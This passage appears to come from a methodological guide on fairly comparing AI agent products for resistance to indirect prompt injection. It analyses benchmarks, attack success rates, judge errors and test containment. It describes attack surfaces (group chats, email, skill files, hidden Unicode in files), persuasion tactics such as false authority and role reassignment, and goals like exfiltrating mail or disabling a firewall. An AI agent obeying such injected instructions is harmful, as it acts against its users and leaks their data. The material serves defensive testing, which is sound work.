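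A newer model may not make up for the loss of a harness's protections. Going by Opus 5's unprotected rate of 3.70% in the same test, a company that moved from Claude in Chrome running Opus 4.8 to its own unprotected agent running Opus 5 would have about seven times the ASR, despite the better model.

Buyers should also ask whether the attackers could adapt to the safeguards. If the vendor only replayed payloads written against the unprotected model, the protected rate will probably make the product look safer than it is.

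### Three designs

The simplest design tests products as shipped. The tester installs each one, keeps the default settings and runs the same scenarios. This shows buyers how often attacks succeed against each product as they would receive it, but not why the results differ. If product A does better than product B, the tester can't tell whether B's vendor should change the model or the harness, or whether A's advantage would survive the next update to either.

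Another design runs many models in one harness to find which resists injections best there. LivePI tests five models in OpenClaw, and INFUSE tests 19 in Mini-SWE-Agent, a plain harness that lets the model run one shell command per turn. This design suits developers who have already chosen a harness and need a model for it. Most public rankings also use it, and their readers tend to assume that the models would rank the same in other harnesses. But a shared harness may not affect all models equally. A model may have been trained to use tools in a different format, or may need more steps than the budget allows, and either could raise or lower its ASR for reasons that have little to do with resisting injections.

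The most informative design runs every model in every harness. It shows how much the ASR changes when only the model changes, how much it changes when only the harness changes, and whether the effect of one depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. With two models and two harnesses, the tester can measure the interaction by finding the difference in ASR between the models in each harness, then subtracting one difference from the other. The tester can rate each model separately if the result is close to zero, but can rate only combinations of model and harness if it is large.

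With 20 scenarios and ten attempts at each, testing three products takes 600 attempts, while testing three models in each of three harnesses takes 1,800. Many commercial products can't be included in such a grid because they run only their vendor's models. A company choosing between finished products wouldn't need most of the results. A grid is worthwhile for developers who can choose both the model and the harness, and for researchers who want to say that a model, rather than a product, is robust.

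### One model in three harnesses

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested part of such a grid. It ran five models in OpenClaw and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two other harnesses as well. These were Nanobot, a lightweight alternative, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with added limits on network and file access. The benchmark has 120 cases, 40 for each of three injection surfaces: email, web pages, and "skill" files, which the agent treats as operating procedures. Each case ran three times, and the majority outcome counted.

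Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Wei and colleagues conclude that changing the harness alone moved the attack success rate by up to 8.6 percentage points.

The percentages raise a problem with that conclusion. With 40 cases per surface, every rate should be a multiple of 2.5%. The OpenClaw rates are, but Nanobot's rate for web pages is 33.3%. The only number of cases per surface, up to 40, that fits all three of Nanobot's rates is 24, which also fits NemoClaw's rates. The counts in this table are inferred from the percentages in this way.

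| Harness | Skill files | Email | Web pages | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 45.0% (18 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 40.0% (48 of 120) |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% (14 of 24) | 58.3% (14 of 24) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 45.8% (33 of 72) |
| Nanobot | 50.0% (12 of 24) | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 33.3% (8 of 24) | 48.6% (35 of 72) |

Wei and colleagues report 2,520 runs, the number that seven combinations of model and harness would produce if each ran all 120 cases three times. They don't explain the mismatch.

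The two smaller tests may not have left out cases at random. The benchmark has eight cases per surface in each of five professional fields, so their 24 cases per surface could be three complete fields. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in IT operations as in the legal field. If the smaller tests left out the legal cases, their rates would have been higher even in an identical harness. Recalculating the OpenClaw rate on only the cases that all three harnesses ran would show whether the choice of cases affected the comparison.

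Even if the cases were comparable, the 8.6-point difference could be due to chance. For 48 successes in 120 cases against 35 in 72, the 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to +23 points. If Nanobot did run all 120 cases, the interval is about −4 to +21. A test that pairs results by case might detect a smaller difference, but it needs each case's result in both harnesses.

Wei and colleagues also report that email attacks succeeded more often than skill-file attacks in Nanobot, while the reverse was true in OpenClaw. This reversal is based on inferred counts of 15 cases against 12.

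In OpenClaw, the ASR ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1, a gap of 35 points with an interval of roughly 23 to 47. ClawSafety therefore provides good evidence that the model affects ASR in OpenClaw, but only weak evidence that the harness affects it for Sonnet 4.6. It tested only one model in more than one harness, so it provides no evidence about whether the harness's effect depends on the model.

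### Replaying attacks that once worked

INFUSE combines 40 command-line tasks with 56 attacks, and its main results come from 26,220 attempts against unprotected agents in Mini-SWE-Agent. Nguyen and colleagues then reran combinations of task and attack that had succeeded there, using the same model, in Claude Code or in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming tool. Of 456 such attacks, 102 (22.4%) worked again, which they describe as a reduction of roughly 78%.

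Chance may explain part of why about three-quarters of the attacks failed in the two commercial harnesses. The attacks were chosen because they had succeeded once, and some of those successes were luck. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks has a 20% chance of success every time it runs. About 200 will succeed the first time. If the tester reruns those 200 in the same harness, about 40 will succeed again, so 80% will seem to have stopped working even though nothing has changed.

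In practice, some attacks work nearly every time and others rarely do, which makes the drop smaller. If 100 attacks have a 90% chance of success and 900 have a 10% chance, the first run produces about 180 successes, 90 from each group. Rerunning those gives 81 successes from the strong attacks and 9 from the weak ones, or 50%. In general, if p is an attack's chance of success, the expected rate on the rerun is

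(average of p²) ÷ (average of p)

INFUSE therefore needs a control that reruns the same 456 attacks in Mini-SWE-Agent. If 80% of them worked again, the change of harness would explain most of the fall to 22.4%, but if only 25% did, it would explain almost none of it. Nguyen and colleagues report no such rerun. They set the models to give the least varied replies possible, which should make successes easier to repeat. However, the AI judge that labelled the runs changed its verdict on about one in ten when asked again, so some of the original successes may have been mislabelled.

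The average of p² is never smaller than the square of the average of p, so the expected rate on a rerun in the same harness can't be lower than the ASR before any selection. Nguyen and colleagues publish that ASR for each model, so the formula allows a partial check.

| Model and new harness | ASR in Mini-SWE-Agent before selection | Attacks replayed | Worked again | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
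| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% | 14–48% |
| GPT-4o-mini in Claude Code | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% | 13–27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% | 27–46% |
| GPT-4o-mini in Codex CLI | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% | 15–29% |
| GPT-5 Nano in Codex CLI | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% | 4–22% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% | 8–29% |

For GPT-4o-mini, a rerun in Mini-SWE-Agent should have succeeded at least 46.5% of the time if the replayed attacks were typical of the successful ones. The actual rates were about 20%, so the selection of attacks that had already succeeded can't explain the whole drop. The same appears true of Gemini 3 Flash. For the other three models, the expected minimum is so low that the replay can't distinguish an effect of the harness from luck.

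The fall for GPT-4o-mini still doesn't show that Claude Code and Codex CLI protected it. It completed the user's task in only 20.5% of the replays in Claude Code and 13.6% of those in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% under attack in Mini-SWE-Agent across the whole benchmark. The sets of tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a small, older model struggled to operate harnesses that vendors had built around other models. An agent that can't finish the user's task will often fail to finish the attacker's as well.

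The replay also left out attacks that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent, though some might have succeeded in the other two harnesses. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the replay doesn't give an ASR for either product.

One comparison within the replay avoids most of these problems. GPT-4o-mini faced the same 90 attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, and 20 worked in the first and 16 in the second, a difference well within chance. The attacks had been selected in a third harness, so the selection favoured neither. A tester who wants to use replays should likewise select the attacks in a harness outside the comparison, or select them on one run and measure every harness, including the one used for selection, on a fresh run.

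### Two models in two browser agents

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of an interaction between harness and model. Its benchmark, StakeBench, places injections in a working copy of an online shop. The study tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. BrowserUse has a single agent that reads and acts in a loop, while NanoBrowser divides the work between a planner and a navigator. Every combination of agent and model ran each of the 156 indirect injection cases three times.

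| ASR per attempt | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.67% | 68.59% | +26.92 points |
| BrowserUse | 52.99% | 53.85% | +0.86 points |
| Change | +11.32 points | −14.74 points | |

Averaged over the two models, the agents look almost equally vulnerable, at 55.13% and 53.42%, but NanoBrowser is much safer with GPT-5 and BrowserUse is much safer with Gemini. Someone who tested only NanoBrowser would have concluded that GPT-5 was much more robust than Gemini, while someone who tested only BrowserUse would have found no meaningful difference between the models.

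The interaction is 26.92 minus 0.86, or about 26 points. Even if we count the three runs of each case as one observation, the 95% interval is about 11 to 41 points, so the apparent significance doesn't come from the repeated runs. But the 156 cases come from only 13 templates, each applied to 12 kinds of product, and a different set of templates could give a different figure.

Wang and colleagues' other measurements suggest one reason for it. With Gemini, BrowserUse got into loops or navigated erratically in 28.85% of attacked runs, compared with 9.83% for NanoBrowser. Some attacks on BrowserUse with Gemini may therefore have failed because the agent had broken down. In a separate test on BrowserUse, attacks of one type succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent had to do the whole task, and 97.2% when it started at the injected text. Based on the run records, Wang and colleagues attribute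 the gap to agents that went wrong before they reached the payload. A better harness could therefore raise a model's ASR by getting it to the payload more reliably. For each combination, testers should report the agent's utility and how often it read the payload.

### Evidence that the harness matters little

A much larger experiment, reported in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), gives more reason to doubt that the harness has a large effect on safety scores. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of harness, and scored 60,112 answers. Gringras published the plan in advance. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in the results, compared with 0.5% for the choice of harness. Two of the harnesses changed the average safety score by less than a percentage point.

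The benchmarks tested for social bias, false beliefs, flattery of the user, and refusal of harmless requests, not injection. They contained no planted instructions for a harness to label, filter or block, so they couldn't show most of the ways a harness affects an injection test. The study is good evidence against the claim that harnesses change safety in general, but weak evidence about injection.

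The choice of harness can account for a small share of the variation and still have an effect that people would care about. The third harness, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered the average score by 7.3 points. When outcomes are pass or fail and about three-quarters are passes, a drop of that size in one of four conditions accounts for roughly 0.5% of the variation. Most of the rest comes from differences between questions.

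An average can also hide opposite effects on different models. On the flattery benchmark, that same harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, as StakeBench also implies. The harness removed the answer options from most of the multiple-choice questions before passing them to the models, so part of the effect came from a change in the test itself. The same could happen in an injection test if a harness shortens or summarises a web page and drops the payload. The agent would then be safe from that payload, but the tester would learn nothing about how the model responds to it.

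*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in each of five harnesses, with 156 cases per combination. The cases tested whether a simulated bank's assistant followed the bank's rules, so this study again did not measure resistance to injection. Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed by only 4.8 points. One model's score ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the harness, which moved it from last place among the four to first, while another's barely changed. But the test for an interaction between model and harness gave a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a pattern at least this uneven would appear about 7% of the time if the harness affected all the models alike. Huyut therefore calls the evidence suggestive. The paper also cites a benchmark of coding agents that found almost the same rate of harmful violations under three harnesses.

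These results make it unlikely that there is a typical "harness effect" that a tester could estimate once and subtract from every product. Some harnesses make almost no difference to some models, but OpenClaw's handling of group chats defeated all five models that Zhao and colleagues tried. It is hard to tell without a test how much a harness will affect a given model.

### When the product's model can't be changed

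Many commercial agents run only their vendor's models, and the vendor may not disclose which version is in use. The tester can then compare the products as shipped and draw conclusions only about them. A finding that attacks succeeded less often on product A than on product B is useful on its own, but showing that A's model is more robust takes more evidence.

If the vendor sells the product's model through an API, the tester can run that model in an open harness on the same scenarios and compare the result with the product's. If the product has an attack success rate of 1% and its model has a rate of 12% in the open harness, much of the product's resistance probably comes from what the vendor built around the model. The comparison is rough because the API version may differ from the one in the product, and the open harness has its own tools and instructions. Running each vendor's model in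 the same open harness at least shows whether the products rank in the same order as their models.

The tester can also change any settings the product exposes, one at a time. These will likely include thinking, permission requests, connected accounts and optional filters. The main result should come from the default settings, since most customers use those, and tests with other settings can help explain it.

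A tester can sometimes swap the model even in a harness built for one vendor's models. INFUSE did this by routing GPT-4o-mini into Claude Code. The tester should check utility before interpreting the result. If the agent completes only a fifth of its tasks, a low attack success rate (ASR) is as likely to reflect a poor fit between model and harness as good protection.

If the product keeps a full log, the tester can record whether the model tried to take the harmful action in each attack attempt and whether the action went through. Suppose the model tries in 40 of 200 attack attempts and the harness stops 38 of them. The ASR is 1%, the same as for a product whose model tried twice and whose harness stopped neither. Customers of both products are equally safe from these particular attacks, but the first product depends almost entirely on its harness's checks. A customer who turns those checks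 off, or reaches the model through the API, could face a rate closer to 20%.

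## Giving every product the same test and scoring it

A comparison with a sound threat model and measure can still go wrong if the test is faulty, and the resulting number may look normal. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one injection benchmark and found that its software had delivered only 4 of its 43 payloads but still counted the other 39 runs as attack attempts. The benchmark had given a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.8%. When Shaw repaired the test and reran the model, the rate was zero.

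### One scenario from start to finish

Take the imaginary company whose staff use a browser agent to buy office supplies. For each scenario, the tester goes through the same steps with every product:

1. **Choose an ordinary task**, such as comparing three listings and putting the cheapest suitable item in the basket. Every product should be able to do it when nobody is attacking, and doing it should require reading the place where the payload will go.
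2. **Build the environment**, with everything the task needs. The benchmark that Shaw audited used one small set of files and emails for all its scenarios, so many legitimate tasks failed because a file didn't exist. It had reported that one model, Gemma 4 12B, couldn't use tools. In Shaw's repaired version, the model completed all ten of a set of simple tool-use tasks.
3. **Place the payload** in a fixed spot, in the format a real attacker would use.
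4. **Run a clean version and an attacked version** from the same starting state, with the payload as the only difference.
5. **Record every action**: what the agent opened, what text reached the model, each tool call with its details, each safeguard's decision, each request for permission and the final reply.
6. **Score the run** before dismantling the environment, while the basket, mailbox and files can still be inspected.
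7. **Reset everything**, including the agent's memory and chat history. Otherwise an instruction that the agent saved during one attempt could affect the next.

The format of the payload can decide the result. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,560 tests on an open-source agent framework, with each attack delivered both as plain text and inside a real file. Payloads in hidden Unicode characters never succeeded as plain text but succeeded 25.5% of the time in files. Testing only with plain text would have missed that weakness.

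A third version of some scenarios, containing a harmless message that looks like an attack, would show whether a product's safeguards also block legitimate messages. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses such look-alikes to measure how often injection detectors raise false alarms.

### Transcripts, containers and live accounts

| Environment | How it works | Realism | Repeatability |
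|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed transcript | The model receives a recording of an earlier run, with the payload inserted, and continues from there | Low | High |
| Isolated container | The agent works in a sealed copy of a computer that the tester creates afresh for each run | Medium to high | High |
| Live test accounts | The agent uses real email, chat and web services through accounts that the tester owns | High | Lower |

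Replay requires few resources and can be quite faithful when the model stays the same. *Prompt-Injection Probes* repeated the tool calls from clean runs of four open models and inserted the payloads where they would have appeared. In 85–89% of pairs of replayed and real attacked runs, the model's input was identical token for token. But each of those replays used the model's own earlier actions. A transcript recorded with product A would give product B a history of steps it might never have taken, using tools it may not have. Replay also bypasses much of the harness, so it suits a developer checking a new version of one model better than a buyer comparing products.

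In a container, the agent really runs commands and changes files, and its mistakes can build up over many steps. INFUSE, the command-line benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, starts a new container for every run. The main drawback is that many commercial agents run on the vendor's servers, so a tester can't put them in a container.

Some tests use a mixed design. Ying and colleagues, for example, ran the framework's real code but replaced its tools with stand-ins, so a command to send an email only wrote a line in a log. This is safe and repeatable, but it requires access to the product's tools. Closed products rarely allow that, so live accounts and websites run by the tester may be the only option for testing them.

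### LivePI, a test on live accounts

LivePI is a good example of a live test. Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw on a rented virtual machine and connected it to test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. OpenClaw also had a browser, a command line and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They invented a user with bank statements, travel plans and work notes, and a script restored these files before each run.

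The benchmark has seven surfaces, twelve families of attack and five harmful goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or turning off the firewall. Of the 420 combinations, Zhao and colleagues used the 169 that were feasible and ran each with five models.

| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (three apps) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
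| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5 differ by one case overall, but attacks by email succeeded ten times against GPT-5.3-Codex and three times against GLM-5. The bottom row would therefore be of little use to a company that planned to connect only email.

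Zhao and colleagues ran real group chat messages through OpenClaw's real code and found that it mislabelled them. A simulated chat that returned messages as tool output would not have revealed the error.

They also acknowledge several limits. They didn't repeat runs or calculate confidence intervals, and four repository cases are too few to estimate a rate. Their main results don't include utility either, so we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 finished the user's to-do list in the 50 document cases where it resisted the attack.

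### What must be equal and what can differ

Every product should get the same request, word for word, and the same account contents, payload and number of attempts. Each product should keep its own tools, safeguards, default settings and vendor instructions to the model, because these are part of what the customer buys.

Access is harder to equalise. Lacking a feature such as sending email is an advantage to a customer who doesn't need it, but it isn't resistance to injection. The tester should compare products on scenarios that all of them can carry out and list missing features separately.

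Products that ask for permission need a simulated user who follows a fixed rule, such as approving only what the original request requires. If a person improvises the answers, the scores will partly depend on that person's mood.

Limits on time and money should be the same too, but the same limit can restrict some products more than others. For example, a dollar buys fewer steps from an expensive model than from a cheap one. The tester can use the clean runs to set limits high enough for every product to finish nearly all of its tasks. The tester can then report how many attacked runs still hit a limit.

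### Did the agent read the payload?

An agent can't follow an instruction it never reads, so an unread payload looks exactly like resistance. Sometimes the payload goes unread because the tester's software never placed it. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the software placed a payload only if the description of its location exactly matched one of four phrases, and it gave no warning when the description didn't match.

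Shaw's replacement won't start if the payload's location doesn't exist, the user's task would never lead the agent there, the task can't be completed in the environment, or the attacker's goal requires a missing tool or data field. These checks catch faults in the design, but the tester also needs to confirm after each run that the payload reached the agent. In the repaired test, Llama 3.1 8B opened the poisoned content in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed the injected instructions. The zero success rate therefore reflects resistance to those payloads, though with 43 attacks the 95% interval still reaches about 8%. Shaw also warns that cruder or adaptive attacks might have worked.

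With a full log, the tester can search for the payload in the text that reached the model. Without one, the tester can confirm from the test shop's server that the agent fetched the page, but the harness may have shortened the page before passing it to the model. To check for this, the tester can put a fact that the task requires, such as the delivery charge, beside the payload. If the agent reports the charge correctly, it almost certainly read that part of the page.

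Suppose products A and B each have 10 successful attacks in 200 attempts, but A read the payload 190 times and B only 100 times. Both have an ASR of 5%, but among attempts where the agent read the payload, the rates are 5.3% for A and 10% for B. Publishing both figures makes sense. B may have avoided the payload through good judgement about which pages to open, or it may have failed to reach the right page, and only the clean runs and the logs can help distinguish the two. The second pair of rates is a less even comparison, because the 100 payloads that B read may have been in easier or harder scenarios than the rest.

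If a product fetches the payload and a filter removes it before the model sees it, the product has stopped the attack, so the attempt should count in its favour.

### Containment and permission

A successful attack in a test makes the agent take a real action, so the tester has to make sure that it can't hurt anyone. Accounts should belong to the tester and contain only invented data. Any money should be an amount the tester can afford to lose. In LivePI, the attackers tried to transfer 0.0001 units of the cryptocurrency Solana, and stolen data went to a mailbox that the researchers controlled.

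The tester should also block outbound connections except those the task needs. But simply blocking them can distort the score, because an agent that gets an error when it tries to send data may try something else or give up. INFUSE redirects this traffic to a harmless destination, so the test records the attempt without leaking the data.

Live tests also put strangers at risk, because a payload on a public page can reach other people's agents. It's better to use a site that only the tested products can open. Zhao and colleagues used public pages for one surface and deleted them after the runs.

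Even a contained test may need permission. The agent vendor's terms may restrict security testing, automated use or the publication of results, and the email, chat and shopping services have their own terms. The tester should read all of them and get written permission where they are unclear. Asking tells the vendor that a test is coming, so the request should describe the kind of testing and the safety measures but leave out the scenarios and account names. If the test is unannounced, the vendor could suspend the account partway through, leaving that product with fewer results than the others.

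### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The most direct way to score an attempt is to inspect the environment afterwards. If the test shop has an order that the user didn't request, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent wrote about it. This works well for orders, transfers and changed files. It misses harmful actions that the agent attempted but a safeguard blocked, and harms that leave no trace outside the reply, such as a summary that omits a deadline.

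A program can instead search the log for particular actions, but the rule has to be precise. The benchmark Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. Many of the users' own tasks required the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and queried the database for its user counted as compromised. When Shaw scored 258 recorded runs by the tool's name, the ASR was 21.7%. It fell to 1.2% when he scored the same runs by what the agent had done with the tool.

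A model judge reads the whole log and decides whether the agent followed the attacker. It can recognise partial compliance and apply rules about the wording of a reply, such as the Arena's requirement that the agent conceal the harmful action. But it makes mistakes, and since the log contains the payload, the attack might influence the judge too.

Two scoring methods can give similar totals without agreeing about which attacks worked. Ying and colleagues scored all their runs with both a program and a model judge. The program scored 5.6% of runs as full successes and the model judge 5.3%, but for payloads in disguised wording, the rates were 13.6% and about 9%. The model judge also scored 7.3% of runs as partial compliance, compared with the program's 2.0%.

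The choice of goals affected the results more than the choice of judge. Three of the 35 attack goals only required the agent to output a certain phrase, and the model judge scored 35.7% of those runs as full successes. For the 32 goals that required an action, such as sending an email, it scored 2.5% of runs as full successes. The three phrase goals therefore produced more than half of all the successes. The 2.5% figure is more relevant to a company worried about unauthorised payments.

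LivePI uses a model judge to read the log and, where the attacker's goal would leave a trace, also checks sent mail, transactions or security settings. It counts an attack as successful only if the injected text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved, so mistakes the agent makes on its own don't count.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge can miss real successes or flag attacks that failed. Let α be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the score that the tester should expect:

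expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the runs from each. Yet one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. Working backwards from these numbers, the judge must have a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

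The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Readers can't detect this problem from overall accuracy, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system.

False positives distort scores most when attacks rarely succeed, as with the best current products. Suppose a judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 3% of failed ones as successes. Products with true attack success rates of 1% and 3% would score about 3.9% and 5.6%. Attacks succeed three times as often against the second product, but its score is less than one and a half times the first's.

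If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

α = (score − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a separate calibration set. In the example above, it gives 0.50 for both systems. But the correction also magnifies chance variation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the judge's quality (TPR minus FPR). At the example's value of 0.6, the confidence interval is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be without the correction, even before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. When successes are rare, having a person read every flagged run and a random sample of the others is usually better.

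Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. Three people labelled 219 INFUSE runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other at κ = 0.85. GPT-4o-mini, the only judge used for INFUSE's published rates, agreed with the human consensus at only 0.53, while a majority vote of three models from different companies reached 0.92.

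The single judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied, and wrongly flagged fewer than one in ten of the rest. The three models had disagreed on nearly half the runs in the sample, so the single judge probably does better on the full benchmark. Even so, INFUSE's published rates may well be too low.

GPT-4o-mini was also about 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards models from its own family than the other two judges. That matters little in INFUSE, where rates run from 3% to 42%, but it could easily reverse the order of two products with rates of 1% and 2%. LivePI has the same weakness because its judge, GPT-5.3, comes from the same family as one of the models it tested. A committee of judges reduces the problem but can't remove errors that all its members share.

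### Utility and the different ways an attack can fail

INFUSE's lowest ASR, the 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, shows why a test must report utility. A spending cap of between $1 and $3 in model charges per task cut Sonnet's runs short. Sonnet completed only 62.5% of tasks with no attacker and 42.5% under attack, compared with 92.5% and 87.8% for GPT-5.4. INFUSE's program checks, which look for traces of harm in the environment, gave Sonnet an ASR of 11.4%, and six of the other 18 models did better.

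An agent with high utility can still be vulnerable to injection. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but attacks on it succeeded 26.3% of the time. It often treated the injected instruction as a step the task required, and carried out both the instruction and the task.

The clean runs need enough repetition to give a useful baseline. INFUSE ran each of its 40 tasks once per model without an attack, so Sonnet's 62.5% is 25 of 40 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 76%.

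Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, argue that a single ASR leaves out too much. An agent may avoid harm without noticing the attack, notice the attack and still cause harm, or stay safe by refusing the user's whole task. The paper scores the outcome, the agent's utility and its awareness of the attack separately. Awareness is useful for diagnosis, but a buyer will probably care more about whether the agent completed the task. The next table shows two invented products with the same ASR of 3%.

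| What happened in 200 attempts | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 6 | 6 |
| A safeguard stopped the attack | 4 | 40 |
| The agent read the payload, ignored it and finished the task | 170 | 60 |
| The agent refused the whole task | 5 | 34 |
| The agent read the payload but failed at the task for another reason | 10 | 30 |
| The agent never read the payload | 5 | 30 |

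Product A mostly resists the attack and continues the user's task. Product B depends heavily on its safeguard, and often avoids the attack only because it does nothing useful. If its vendor made it more capable without making it more resistant, its ASR could rise. For runs in the top two rows, the tester should also record whether the product finished the user's task, since a good safeguard can block one action and let the rest continue.

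A refusal does not always mean the agent resisted the attack. Ying and colleagues classed 68.4% of their runs as explicit refusals, based partly on whether the final answer resembled one. But an agent can produce such an answer by rejecting either the planted instruction or the user's request. Refusals were rare in INFUSE, but in an earlier set of 100, the agent had failed to complete the user's task in 98. Some agents had stopped because of a planted message that the task was forbidden or impossible. Such a refusal is a successful attack if the attacker's aim was to prevent the work.

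Some agents are too weak to test. One of Shaw's models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten simple tool-use tasks, and Shaw reported its security as "unmeasurable" instead of giving it a low ASR. A product comparison can do the same by setting a minimum utility for the clean runs in advance and giving no ASR to any product below it.

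## Choosing and varying the injected instructions

A fair test gives every product the same payloads, so it can find only the weaknesses those payloads exploit. If every payload is an urgent email, the test doesn't measure resistance to injections in web pages or to calmer requests, and a vendor that has trained its model on urgent emails will have an advantage.

### Features to vary

The table below lists six features worth varying, with examples for the browser agent that buys office supplies.

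| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Surface | A shop listing, an email in the user's inbox, an attached price list |
| Position in the task | A page the agent opens at the start, or one it opens just before filling the basket |
| Wording | Length, language, formatting, resemblance to the surrounding text |
| Kind of persuasion | A bare request, a claim of authority, an appeal to the user's interests |
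| Harmful goal | An unwanted order, or mailbox text sent to a stranger |
| Closeness of the goal to the task | A dearer item in the same basket (close), or a changed account password (distant) |

The surface can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. Zhao and colleagues' attacks always succeeded through group chat but rarely through email.

Position matters mainly because agents often finish before they reach a late payload. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, on 20 scenarios, with the payload planted in a different tool result each time. The last two columns follow from Rashidi's counts of runs that ended before reaching the payload.

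| Payload placed in | Successes in 20 runs | Runs that reached the payload | Success rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 (60%) | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 (20%) | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 (10%) | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by two-thirds between the first and second positions, mostly because fewer runs reached the payload. Among runs that did reach it, the rate barely changed. Each task needed only three tool calls, so an agent would normally finish before the fourth or fifth position. Two products may also open the same pages in different orders, so "the third page" may not be the same page for both. It's safer to define the position by content, such as the listing that contains a price the agent needs, and to use runs without an injection to confirm that every product reaches it.

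Rashidi also tried four kinds of persuasion on the same scenarios. A plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 runs, a claim of authority in 12, and a payload that assigned the agent a new role in 15. Rashidi reports no significant differences, but compared each kind only with the claim of authority. Comparing the plain request with the new role by the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004, or about 0.02 after correcting for the six possible pairs, so the kind of persuasion probably did matter for this model. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the payloads that claimed authority, at any position, partly because it called fewer tools.

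The most effective kind of persuasion may depend on the type of agent. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 strategies and identified the three most successful against each of three types: tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents. Only one strategy was in the top three for more than one type.

Testers who vary an instruction's wording can easily overlook its length. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared automated attackers whose successful payloads had median lengths from 31 to 219 words. The longer ones fit in a product review but not in a calendar title. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test that used only places that could hold a payload of any length, so the results may not apply to short fields.

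Harmful goals vary in difficulty, as Ying and colleagues' results for phrases and actions showed. There has been less research on the effect of how close the goal is to the user's task. Dziemian and colleagues made every harmful action resemble what the agent was already doing, and left other degrees of closeness to future work. When the user asked for a stapler, a safeguard that compares each action with the user's request should catch a password change more easily than the purchase of a more expensive stapler. A test with only distant goals would therefore overstate the resistance of products that rely on such a safeguard. Distant goals also tend to be more serious, so the tester should include both minor and serious harms at each distance to separate the effects of distance and severity.

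Three surfaces, three positions, three kinds of persuasion, and two values for each of the other features make 216 combinations, so testing each one ten times on three products takes 6,480 attempts. A balanced subset, in which, for example, each kind of persuasion appears equally often on each surface, needs far fewer. Without that balance, the tester can't tell whether a product is weak on email or weak against the kind of payload that was sent by email. A balanced subset shows the average effect of each feature but may miss effects that depend on a particular combination.

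### Four sources of attacks

| Source | Cost | Fairness between products | Repeatability |
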